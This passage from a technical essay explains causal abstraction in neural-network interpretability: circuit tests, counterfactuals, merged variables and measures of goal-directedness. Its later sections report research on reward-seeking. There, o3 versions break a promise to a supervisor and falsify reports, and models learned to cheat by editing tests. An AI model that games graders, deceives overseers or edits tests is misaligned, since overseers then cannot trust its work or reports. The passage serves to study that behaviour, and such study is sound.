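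The theory covers variables with finitely many values, and its user has to specify the sources. The sources are easy to specify for three random digits but not for ordinary text, where no obvious set of independent choices produced the words. Garrabrant and colleagues mention interpretability as a possible application but don't develop it.

### Testing whether two features interact

Explanations of a network often include the claim that two features don't interact, or that nothing outside a circuit matters to a task. Both are independence claims, which we can test directly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tests the second kind. If a circuit contains everything a network uses for a task, then the network's performance on an input with the circuit removed should be independent of the full network's performance on that input.

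They recorded both scores for each input and measured their dependence with a statistic that can detect any kind of relationship, not just a straight line. They then shuffled the scores so that each was paired with one from a random input, and checked whether the real pairing showed more dependence than the shuffled ones. Two circuits built into networks by hand passed, as did a circuit for continuing repeated sequences. Three others failed: the "Mary and John" circuit, one that completes a range of years with a later year, and one that completes code documentation.

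The failures are evidence that the rest of the network retains something relevant to those tasks. However, some dependence could also arise if an unusual word makes a sentence harder for any part of the network to process. Passing the test shows only that no dependence was found among the inputs sampled.

We can test whether two features are independent in the same way, by recording both on many inputs and comparing the real pairs with shuffled ones. To test whether they are independent given a third variable with a few possible values, we shuffle only among inputs where that variable has the same value.

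This test can't establish whether one feature affects the other inside the network. Two features may be correlated only because the texts mention the corresponding things together. To test whether feature A has no effect on feature B, we need to do an interchange intervention on A and check whether B changes. We should check all the activations assigned to B, not just their translated value. In the adder with the spare copy, changing *z* leaves the value of S₁ the same, but one of the two neurons assigned to S₁ changes every time.

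## Do counterfactuals survive?

A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened on a single input if something had been different, whereas an independence is a fact about many inputs taken together. A small model can predict the average effect of every intervention correctly and still be wrong about individual cases. How serious this problem is for a description of a network depends on how much of each case the description leaves out.

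### Three kinds of agreement

Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, define agreement separately for each level of Pearl's hierarchy, and call the levels layers. For any event *h* in the high-level model, we add up the probabilities of all the low-level values that translate to it. The two models are consistent for that event if the total equals the probability in the high-level model:

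Σ P_L(v) = P_H(h), summing over every v with τ(v) = h

The layers differ in the kind of event:

| Layer | Events whose probabilities must match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| observations | values when nobody intervenes | X is 1 and Y is 1 |
| interventions | values after an intervention | Y is 1 after someone sets X to 1 |
| counterfactuals | results that one case would have under different interventions | Y would be 0 with X at 0, and 1 with X at 1 |

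Some low-level quantities have no counterpart in the high-level description, and consistency doesn't constrain them. For example, if a description replaces the amounts of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish with its total calories, we can't use it to find the probability that the dish contains 5 grams of carbohydrate, since 5 grams of protein would supply the same 20 calories.

A model that matches every observation can be badly wrong about interventions. In an example from Xia and Bareinboim, patients can take two doses of a cancer drug. Wealthier patients are more likely to take both, and the drug helps only them. Among patients who take both doses, 85% recover. The high-level model has one variable for whether the treatment is complete and another for whether the patient recovers, and its rule is that completing the treatment gives an 85% chance of recovery. This matches all observational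 data on the two variables, but if doctors gave both doses to everyone, only 50% would recover. Another model with the same two variables, plus a hidden cause that affects both, correctly predicts 50%, so the error doesn't come from the choice of variables.

The abstract causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this. Informally, a high-level model that is consistent with the low-level one on some layer of the causal hierarchy will almost never be consistent with it on the layers above. We need further information, such as the causal graph, to draw conclusions about a higher layer from a lower one.

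Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model is a constructive abstraction of a low-level one if and only if the two are consistent on observations, interventions and counterfactuals, ignoring differences between models that don't affect any counterfactual. So if a small model is an exact constructive abstraction of a network, its counterfactuals about the variables it keeps are correct.

### Two models that no trial can tell apart

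The standard example of how interventions and counterfactuals differ uses two coins. Let U be a hidden fair coin, and let X be a second fair coin whose value an experimenter can also set. In the first model, Y copies U. In the second, Y is X xor U, which is 1 if X and U differ and 0 if they are the same.

| U | First model, X = 0 | First model, X = 1 | Second model, X = 0 | Second model, X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
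| 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
| 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |

Each column contains one 0 and one 1, so Y is 1 half the time in both models, whether we observe X or set it.

Suppose we have seen X = 0 and Y = 0, and want to know what Y would have been if X had been 1. We first work out the hidden coin's value from what we saw, which gives U = 0 in both models. We then keep U = 0, set X to 1, and recompute Y. The result is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second.

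If X is a drug and Y is recovery, the drug affects no one in the first model, while in the second it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harms everyone who would otherwise have recovered. Under either model, a trial of any size would show a 50% recovery rate with and without the drug.

Rubenstein and colleagues' definition of abstraction compares probability distributions, so under it each model in this pair is an exact transformation of the other. The pair fails Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions, which require the models to match in each starting condition, because no value of the second model's coin makes Y the same for both values of X.

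Interventions do narrow down the counterfactuals. Let p₀ and p₁ be the probabilities that Y is 1 after someone sets X to 0 and to 1. The share of cases in which Y would be 0 with X = 0 but 1 with X = 1 is at least p₁ − p₀ and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. For the two coins, the range is 0% to 50%, and the two models lie at its ends. If p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 99%, the range is only 98% to 99%. The range is widest when the average effect is weak, which is also when people are most tempted to conclude that a variable doesn't matter.

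### When a second run settles the question

The hidden coin is a problem because nobody can hold it fixed and try the other value of X. In a network that doesn't sample its output, the input plays the coin's role, since it determines every activation. An experimenter can hold the input fixed, change one thing, and run the network again.

Interchange interventions do this, so each swap directly tests a counterfactual about one input. In the adder, for example, the network and the small model agree on what the output for 1, 3, 5 would have been if S₁ had been 9. If the small model is right for every input under every intervention, it is also right about every combination of results, and the gap between the two upper layers disappears.

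An imperfect score guarantees less about how two swaps would compare on the same input, because that comparison requires the small model to be right about both. Suppose the small model gives the right output on 90% of inputs after each of two swaps. If the two sets of failures have no input in common, it is right about both swaps on only 80% of inputs.

Scores that compare only averages, as causal scrubbing usually does, can miss errors in individual cases. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) avoids this because it compares the two outputs for each pair of inputs before averaging.

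Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic, and regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. In one of their examples, a prompt has tricked a model into complying with a harmful request, and they ask what change to the activations would have made it refuse. But anyone with the prompt and the weights can test a specific change by making it and looking at the output. Their pessimism is better founded when the question is about a concept instead of an activation. "Would the model have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which activations represent that recognition and what values they should take.

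### When part of the case is hidden

Small models usually leave out most of the input, and the omitted parts act like the hidden coin. Suppose a network screens job applications and accepts half of them, and a small model of it has variables only for the applicant's gender and the decision. The small model treats the rest of the application as chance, and its rule is that half of the applicants of each gender are accepted.

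This rule fits both a network that ignores gender and one that reverses its decision whenever the gender on the form changes. If the rest of the form splits applicants evenly between those a network accepts and those it rejects when gender is set to male, the acceptance rate is also 50% when gender is set to female. The first network would still reject a rejected woman if her form said she was a man, while the second would accept her. The small model can't distinguish these cases. Running the network again on her complete form, with only the gender changed, shows what it would have decided. A larger version of the small model could also show this if it included the other parts of the form that affect the decision.

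Sampling adds a hidden random factor even when the whole input is known. A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, and software then usually draws one at random. A simple sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per word, each as long as that word's probability. It then draws a random number *r* from that range and picks the word whose interval contains *r*.

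Suppose the words A, B and C have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and an intervention on some activation would change these to 20%, 30% and 50%. The original run produced B. Whether the intervention would have changed the word depends on the order in which the sampler lays out the intervals:

| Order of the intervals | Values of *r* that originally give B | Word those values give after the intervention |
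|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 to 0.8 | C |
| B, A, C | 0 to 0.3 | B |

Both samplers follow the network's probabilities exactly, and the intervention leaves the probability of B at 30%, so an experiment that only counts words could not distinguish them. An experimenter can still get an answer by reusing the same random number, but that answer will depend partly on the sampler. The problem grows in a longer text, because one changed word alters the probabilities of all the words after it.

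Asking about the probabilities themselves is safer. That the intervention would have raised the probability of C from 20% to 50% on this prompt is also a counterfactual, and we can confirm it with a second run without considering the sampler.

### Which values may be merged

Merging values also leaves out part of a case. It is harmless under the abstract invariance condition, which the cheap insurance plans violated. The condition requires that if two low-level settings translate to the same high-level values, the low-level mechanisms turn both into the same high-level results for every value of the hidden causes.

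The requirement must hold for every value of the hidden causes, so it is stricter than a comparison of average effects. In the second coin model, Y is 1 half the time after either intervention on X, so merging X = 0 and X = 1 would preserve the average effects of interventions. But for any given U, the two settings produce opposite values of Y, so the merge would violate the requirement and lose the counterfactuals.

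Xia and Bareinboim (2024) prove that a high-level model consistent on all three layers exists exactly when the low-level model, or one with all the same counterfactuals, satisfies the condition. They also show how to build it. The high-level model keeps the same hidden causes. To compute a variable, we choose any low-level setting that fits the current high-level values, apply the original mechanisms, and translate the result. The condition ensures that every such setting gives the same translated result.

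Their version of the cholesterol example shows how a merge can fail. Each kind of cholesterol is either low (0) or high (1), and the risk of heart disease is high only if LDL is high and HDL is low:

| HDL | LDL | Risk of heart disease | Total | LDL minus HDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 0 |

A total of 1 covers one setting with a risk of 10% and another with a risk of 90%. A high-level model must assign a single risk to "set the total to 1", so it will be wrong about at least one of them. The difference between LDL and HDL works better because the two settings it merges have the same effect on the heart. In this simplified model, we could go further and keep only a yes-or-no variable for whether LDL is high while HDL is low.

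We could find that variable only because we knew the mechanism. Kroeger, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) explain in *Learning Invariances for Causal Abstraction Inference* that without such knowledge, only merging nothing is guaranteed to satisfy the condition. In their example, one picture of an animal is a rotated copy of another. Merging the two is harmless if a later variable records whether the animal is a cat or a dog, but not if it records whether the animal is lying on its side.

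Their remedy is to use known invariances, meaning changes to a variable that make no difference to anything it directly affects. Values connected by a chain of such changes can safely share a high-level value. For example, if three districts vote for one of two candidates and the order of the votes doesn't matter, the eight possible results reduce to four totals. Under majority rule, two values would be enough, but knowing that the order is irrelevant doesn't justify reducing the four totals to two.

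We can test a proposed merge in a neural network by swapping activations, as in causal scrubbing, between inputs that give the high-level variable the same value. If the output changes, the merged activations differ in some way that later parts of the network use. An unchanged output supports the merge only for the inputs we tried.

### What remains when the condition fails

In the insurance example, Xia and Bareinboim handled a violation by letting a high-level intervention stand for a random choice among low-level values. They call the resulting model a projected abstraction in their 2025 paper. It splits a merged variable into a part the description keeps and a part it loses. The lost part becomes a hidden cause in the mechanisms of later variables.

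In the cholesterol model, people with a total of 1 are equally likely to have the harmful or the harmless combination, whatever their diet. If the random choice follows these proportions, setting the total to 1 gives a risk of 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. This is the correct average, but each person with a total of 1 has a risk of either 90% or 10%.

We can infer something about the lost part from an observed outcome. If a person with a total of 1 has heart disease, the probability that they have the harmful combination rises from 50% to 90%. So a projected abstraction can still support probabilistic conclusions about an individual. But it can't express the question of what would have happened to that person with the other combination, because both combinations have the same high-level value.

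The average also depends on the proportions of LDL and HDL. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* includes a version of the example in which each unit of LDL raises a heart disease score by 2 and each unit of HDL lowers it by 1. A model fitted to observations of total cholesterol predicts a rise of 0.5 for each unit of the total. This prediction is correct for a diet that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each, but wrong for a diet that adds one unit of LDL alone, which raises the score by 2, or one unit of HDL alone, which lowers it by 1.

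Kroeger and colleagues point out that projected abstractions need extra assumptions about the random choice and allow fewer conclusions from the same data. The graph may also need more arrows to account for the lost details. For a neural network, it is natural to draw the activations from ordinary runs in which the variable has the desired value. The prediction then applies to a typical run, but it may fail for a specific edit, such as adding a steering vector, that produces unusual activations for that value.

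### Which actions count as interventions

The two diets also raise the question of whether a diet that adds only LDL has intervened on total cholesterol. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* distinguishes actions, which people perform on a real system, from interventions, which are operations in a model. Someone has to supply a rule for which actions count as which interventions. Relative to that rule, a model is interventionally valid if every action has the effect the model predicts for the corresponding intervention.

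If an action counts as setting total cholesterol only when it changes nothing else in the model, no experiment can refute a model that fits the observations. The paper proves that every such model is interventionally valid under this rule, even if the models disagree about which variable causes which. For example, the diet that adds only LDL also changes how the heart disease score depends on the total. Under the rule, it did not set total cholesterol alone, so the bad prediction doesn't count against the model.

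An alternative rule counts an action as setting a variable to a certain value if it leaves the variable at that value. Experiments can refute models under this rule, but the paper shows that an accepted definition of abstraction can then turn a valid model into an invalid one. The example is the four-valued variable described by two binary ones. The variable is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the available actions set it to one of these values. The high-level model represents the values as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and treats the digits as two unrelated fair coins. It is a τ-abstraction of the original model.

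Setting the number to 1 makes the second digit 0, so under the rule it counts as setting the second digit to 0. The high-level model predicts that the first digit will still be random after this intervention, but it is always 0, as the original model correctly predicts.

Defenders of the definition can reply that it never pairs those two interventions. Beckers and Halpern derive the translation of interventions from τ, which turns "set the number to 1" into "set both digits to 0", and the high-level model predicts that result correctly. No available action translates as "set the second digit to 0", so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Anyone who needs to set each digit separately can require a strong abstraction, which this one is not. They could also allow a new kind of action that sets the second digit to 0 without affecting the first, by changing 2 to 1 and 4 to 3 and leaving the other numbers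 alone.

The rule itself is also open to question. Suppose X₁ and X₂ vary independently, and X₃ is their sum plus some noise. If someone sets X₁ and X₂ together, the action also counts as setting X₁ alone. The model predicts that X₂ will still vary when only X₁ is set, so the rule makes the model invalid, even though it correctly describes how the three variables work. Replacing X₁ and X₂ with their sum produces a valid model. The paper presents this as a reason to prefer high-level models, but it seems at least as good a reason to distrust the rule.

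The paper's deeper objection, which is harder to answer, is that a translation pairs interventions in one model with interventions in another, so we still need to know which actions count as interventions in the low-level model. If we appeal to a still more detailed model, the same question arises there. The paper grants that neural networks are an exception, because it is clear what it means to overwrite an activation, so the objection has little force against interchange interventions. It has more force against other ways of changing a network. For example, developers who want a language model to be more honest might train it on human ratings, or on feedback based on a written set of principles. A high-level model with a variable for honesty doesn't predict the effect of either unless someone works out how the training changes the activations that the variable stands for and the rest of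 the network.

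## Does goal-directedness survive?

Most of the interventions so far change a variable and leave all the other rules alone. Claims about goals involve a different kind of change. If a mouse runs right in order to get cheese, it would run left if the cheese were on the left, and it would learn another route if the usual one stopped working. A small model may predict every move the mouse makes today but not whether it would adapt in either case.

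Formal work represents a goal as a utility function, which gives better outcomes higher numbers. One approach tests whether a system adapts when its actions have new consequences. Another measures how well a utility function predicts what the system does.

### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block the water as well as a valve does, but it isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

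In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so 75% of the time the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and 25% of the time it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, choosing left gets the cheese with probability 0.7, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left.

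A mechanized causal model can represent this kind of learning because it represents the mechanism of each ordinary variable as another variable, called a mechanism variable. In the example, the mechanism variables are the slipperiness of the ice, the usual place of the cheese and the mouse's policy. Mechanism variables can influence one another, so an arrow from the slipperiness of the ice to the mouse's policy means that the mouse adapts its policy to how slippery the ice is. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), by Hammond and colleagues, developed such models for games with several players. It uses rationality relations to describe how players choose policies. A rationality relation lists the policies a player might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. The most common relation lists the policies with the highest expected utility, but others can describe players who reason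 imperfectly.

In an ordinary intervention, an experimenter might pick up the mouse and put it on the left in one trial. The mouse had no warning, so its policy stays the same. A mechanism intervention applies to every trial, so the mouse can learn from it.

The mouse adapts both to the ice and to the usual place of the cheese, so we can't identify its goal from adaptation alone. Kenton and colleagues separate goals from means by cutting connections in the model. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse has no reason to respond to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. Nothing in the model comes after the cheese, so the cheese counts as the goal. A further check is to cut the connections between the mouse's choice and everything it affects. If the mouse still responded to the ice, it would not be responding for the sake of an outcome.

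Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions. Two of these are demanding. Agents must always respond optimally to a change, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable follow any deterministic rule.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding some of its actions. The training process is an agent, but the trained network generally isn't, because its weights no longer change.

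Interpretability experiments usually study networks with fixed weights. Swapping activations in such a network can't show what it would have learned if its actions had led to different consequences during training. Language models are a harder case because they can respond to information in the prompt about the consequences of their actions without any change to their weights.

### How well does a goal predict behavior?

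Kenton and colleagues' test shows only whether a system is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how goal-directed a system is. The measure follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior.

Their mouse has no ice to deal with. It sees the cheese, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and goes toward it 80% of the time. We calculate its goal-directedness in four steps:

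1. Choose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the real mouse.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats every option as equally likely.

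For a single decision, this gives:

G = max_q E[ log q(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

D is the direction the mouse takes, S is the location of the cheese, and n is the number of options. E is the average over the mouse's actual behavior, and q ranges over the policies from step 2. In this example, the mouse goes toward the cheese under these policies with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where β measures how strongly the utility function governs the choice. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives a probability of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8.

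The average log probability of this prediction is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for a 50/50 guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best prediction is certain and has a log probability of 0, so the mouse scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because the measure doesn't distinguish between seeking an outcome and avoiding it.

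Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, and the score is 0 if the decision can't affect the outcome. If we don't know the utility function, we can use the highest score that any utility function over the chosen variables achieves.

MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness in a small simulated world with a cliff. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8 nats with respect to that goal. When the goal covered three squares, the best policy scored only 16.8, because more policies do well on an easy goal by accident. But when they searched over utility functions, both policies scored about 34. The second policy headed for the nearest of the three squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behavior better than the goal it was optimal for. The goal that best predicts a system's behavior can therefore differ from the one its designers set.

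The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes would therefore tell us little. The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first move and then spend their time in different places.

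### How a goal can vanish

Suppose we describe only the direction taken by the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time. The cheese is on each side half the time, so the mouse goes right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. A fair coin correctly describes this variable, as it does for the mouse that always gets the cheese, but a coin has no goal.

The table compares four descriptions of the 80% mouse.

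| Variables kept | What the mouse appears to do | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|
| location of the cheese, direction, outcome | go toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| toward or away, outcome | go toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| direction, outcome | choose a side at random | 0 |
| direction | choose a side at random | 0 |

The second description merges location and direction into one variable. It still keeps the goal, because the outcome depends only on whether the mouse goes toward the cheese. The third description keeps the outcome but loses the goal. If an experimenter sets the direction without knowing where the cheese is, the mouse gets the cheese half the time whichever way it goes, so no utility function over the outcome favors one direction.

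Neither of the last two descriptions has a variable for the location of the cheese, so moving the cheese can't be translated into either of them, and the guarantee of an exact abstraction doesn't cover it. If we put the cheese on the right in every trial, the mouse goes right 80% of the time, not 50%. The coin description never had to match the mouse's behavior when the cheese is moved, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.

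Leaving out a variable can also replace one goal with another. If we drop the cheese from the model of the mouse on ice, the mouse's position becomes the last variable, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure labels it as the goal. They accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes.

### How a goal can appear

In actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, two parts together seem to pursue reward, though neither maximizes it alone. The critic estimates the reward for each action and is trained only to make these estimates accurate. The actor only picks the action with the highest estimate.

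For example, suppose action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action B leads there with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each action leads to state 0. State 1 gives a reward with probability 0.8 and state 0 with probability 0.1. The expected reward is then 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24 for A and 0.73 for B. The table shows what happens if we swap the two states' reward probabilities.

| | True value of A | True value of B | Critic's estimates of A and B | Actor picks |
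|---|---|---|---|---|
| original rewards | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.24, 0.73 | B |
| rewards exchanged, critic adapts | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.66, 0.17 | A |
| rewards exchanged, critic held fixed | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.24, 0.73 | B |

The actor and critic together always pick the action with the higher expected reward, provided the critic can adapt. If we hold the critic fixed, the actor keeps picking B, even though B is now the worse action.

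Kenton and colleagues use this case to show how a plausible diagram can mislead. If we treat only the critic as an agent and the actor as part of its surroundings, a standard analysis of incentives implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. They suggest a coarser diagram with a single agent that pursues reward, but do not prove it valid.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, supply the proof by extending causal abstraction to mechanism variables. In a mechanized abstraction, τ still translates the values of ordinary variables, but ω now translates interventions on mechanisms. For every such intervention *y* that has a translation, the two models must satisfy:

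P_L(τ(V) | do(*y*)) = P_H(V\* | do(ω(*y*)))

V and V\* are the ordinary variables of the low-level and high-level models. Policies can depend on one another, so a model may have several solutions. In that case, the two models must have the same set of distributions. In a strong abstraction, every high-level setting has a low-level counterpart.

In the actor-critic case, the high-level model keeps the action, the state and the reward, and its agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this model is a strong mechanized abstraction and that its agent maximizes reward. The model leaves out the critic, so it doesn't cover the last row of the table. The actor and critic have the goal only as a pair, and only while the critic can adapt.

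Two agents with the same goal don't always form a single agent. Suppose two players each choose 0 or 1. Both get 1 point if they both choose 0, 2 points if they both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each player picks the best response to the other's choice, they can settle on either matching pair, even two 0s, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 for both, so describing the players as a single agent isn't valid. That description becomes valid if each player correctly expects the other to adapt and chooses accordingly.

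### When can't abstraction create a goal?

If we allow any utility function, everything is an agent. A rock maximizes a utility function that gives every outcome the same value, because under that function no behavior is better than any other. This description is consistent with anything the rock could do, so we can't use it to predict what the rock will do.

Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one whose behavior, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The rock fails this condition because it never adapts. However, the condition doesn't exclude the constant utility function. A system that changes its behavior for no useful reason still adapts, and its behavior maximizes a constant utility, as any behavior does. To claim that a system has a particular goal, we need to show that its behavior changes in the direction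 that the goal predicts.

They also prove a first result about when a high-level variable can't be a non-trivial agent. It applies to strong mechanized abstractions and has two conditions:

- The value map for the variable's direct causes is one-to-one, so it merges none of their values.
- The low-level mechanisms behind the variable are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

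The proof compares any two settings of the other high-level mechanisms. Because the abstraction is strong, both settings have low-level counterparts. The mechanisms behind the variable are the same in both, so the variable behaves the same way at the low level when given the same inputs. The translation merges none of those inputs, so the variable also behaves the same way at the high level, which means it doesn't adapt.

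This result does not apply to the actor-critic pair, because the actor's policy changes when the critic's estimates do, which violates the second condition. To illustrate the first condition, suppose a toy mouse always turns right at a red light and left at a blue one. If our description includes only that a light is on, the toy will seem to change its policy when we replace the red bulbs with blue ones, although its rule is the same.

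A trained network with fixed weights meets the second condition because changes in its surroundings don't alter the weights. But useful descriptions of networks nearly always merge values, so they often fail the first condition. The result therefore rules out few of the goals people might ascribe to a network. It does suggest checking whether an apparent change of policy disappears when we describe the inputs in more detail.

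### Are countries agents?

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested an approximate version of their definition. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. The interventions reduced how much individual citizens benefit from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The high-level model treats each country as a single agent with a utility function of the same form as a citizen's.

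The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences, and tested it on 500 others. The baseline always predicts the outcome that would occur without the intervention. The errors in the table are sums over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Error of the high-level model | Error of the baseline | Reduction in error |
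|---|---|---|---|
| payments make honest voting worthwhile, and the country maximizes the total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| the median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| a randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Under the first rule, the high-level model is provably exact, because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility function of the same form. The remaining error comes from the learned translation. The result for the median is more informative, because we have no guarantee in advance that a country that votes this way will behave like one agent with such a utility function.

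With a random dictator, the high-level model does 9.3% worse than the baseline. This doesn't prove that the countries lack goals, because the baseline's error is also large. Most of the variation therefore comes from who happens to be chosen as dictator, which no single prediction can capture.

The baseline in this comparison ignores the interventions, so any model that learned from them could beat it. To show that treating countries as agents helps, the researchers would need to compare their model with a network trained to predict pollution directly.

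### Plans and goals in trained networks

Evidence about goals in trained networks is more limited, and ordinary performance isn't enough to identify a network's goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a network that learned to run to the right through a game level instead of going for the coin that earned its reward. Both goals led to the same behavior in training, because the coin was at the right-hand end, but they lead to different behavior if the coin is moved.

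Language models can also select a target before they act. In its study of how Claude adds numbers, Anthropic also found that Claude plans rhymes. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the concept "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed the concept, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", Claude wrote a line that led up to "green", although it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The planned word therefore influences how Claude builds the line, but these edits don't show why Claude chose it. To test whether Claude chose the word for its rhyme, we would change the end of the first line and see whether the planned word changed too.

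Højmark and colleagues test a goal more directly. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers, and the model may learn to aim for a high score instead of what its users or developers want. They call this reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both goals produce the same behavior, as the two goals did in the game. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about the grader, meaning information about it that affects what the model does.

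Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking in this setting.

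The contrast between grader and users is essential, because a model that learns only that the grader prefers a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made this kind of inference. It read that European law required a certain style and adopted that style, reasoning that the leadership must support the law.

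The researchers tested the method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right target each time. But on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible, but it leaves the method less well tested for users than for the other two targets.

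They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

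| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| early in training | 40% | 24% |
| late in training | 87% | 9% |

A late version that learned only that the grader rewards honesty would look trustworthy in this test, at 9%, but the 87% shows how much that result depends on what the model believes about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave the same pattern. In tests of coding style, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and European law changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to all kinds of documents.

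Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks, where both learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents never mentioned cheating, so these models had probably learned something broader than a few ways to cheat.

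The evidence for growth during training comes from one run of one model, and mostly from short tasks. Training on documents also produces a new model, which may differ from the original in unintended ways. The method can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid being changed.

These experiments also don't locate the belief inside the network, though Højmark and colleagues mention one result that goes further. Anthropic found that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. The drop in reward is some evidence that this representation normally helps the network score well, although steering can change behavior through directions that a network doesn't normally use.

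### What must a test of goals change?

A high-level model can support a claim about a goal only if the test includes changes to the consequences of the system's actions. The system must also have a way to respond to these changes, through further training, new information in its input, or documents like those that Højmark and colleagues used. Interchange interventions on a frozen network can show where it represents a target, but they don't test how it responds to changed consequences unless the inputs describe them.

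| What the test changes | What it can distinguish |
|---|---|
| the consequences of actions | a goal from a fixed habit |
| one possible goal without the other | goals that normally lead to the same behavior, such as the coin and the right-hand end |
| whether actions affect the outcome at all | adapting for the sake of the outcome from adapting for no purpose |
| whether a part that the description omits can adapt | a goal of the whole system from a goal of one part |

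To preserve goal-directedness, the high-level model needs variables for the outcome and for the information that guides the system toward it, and the translation between the network and the model has to cover changes to these variables. The model should also predict which way each change will shift the behavior, preferably for changes that were not used to choose the utility function.

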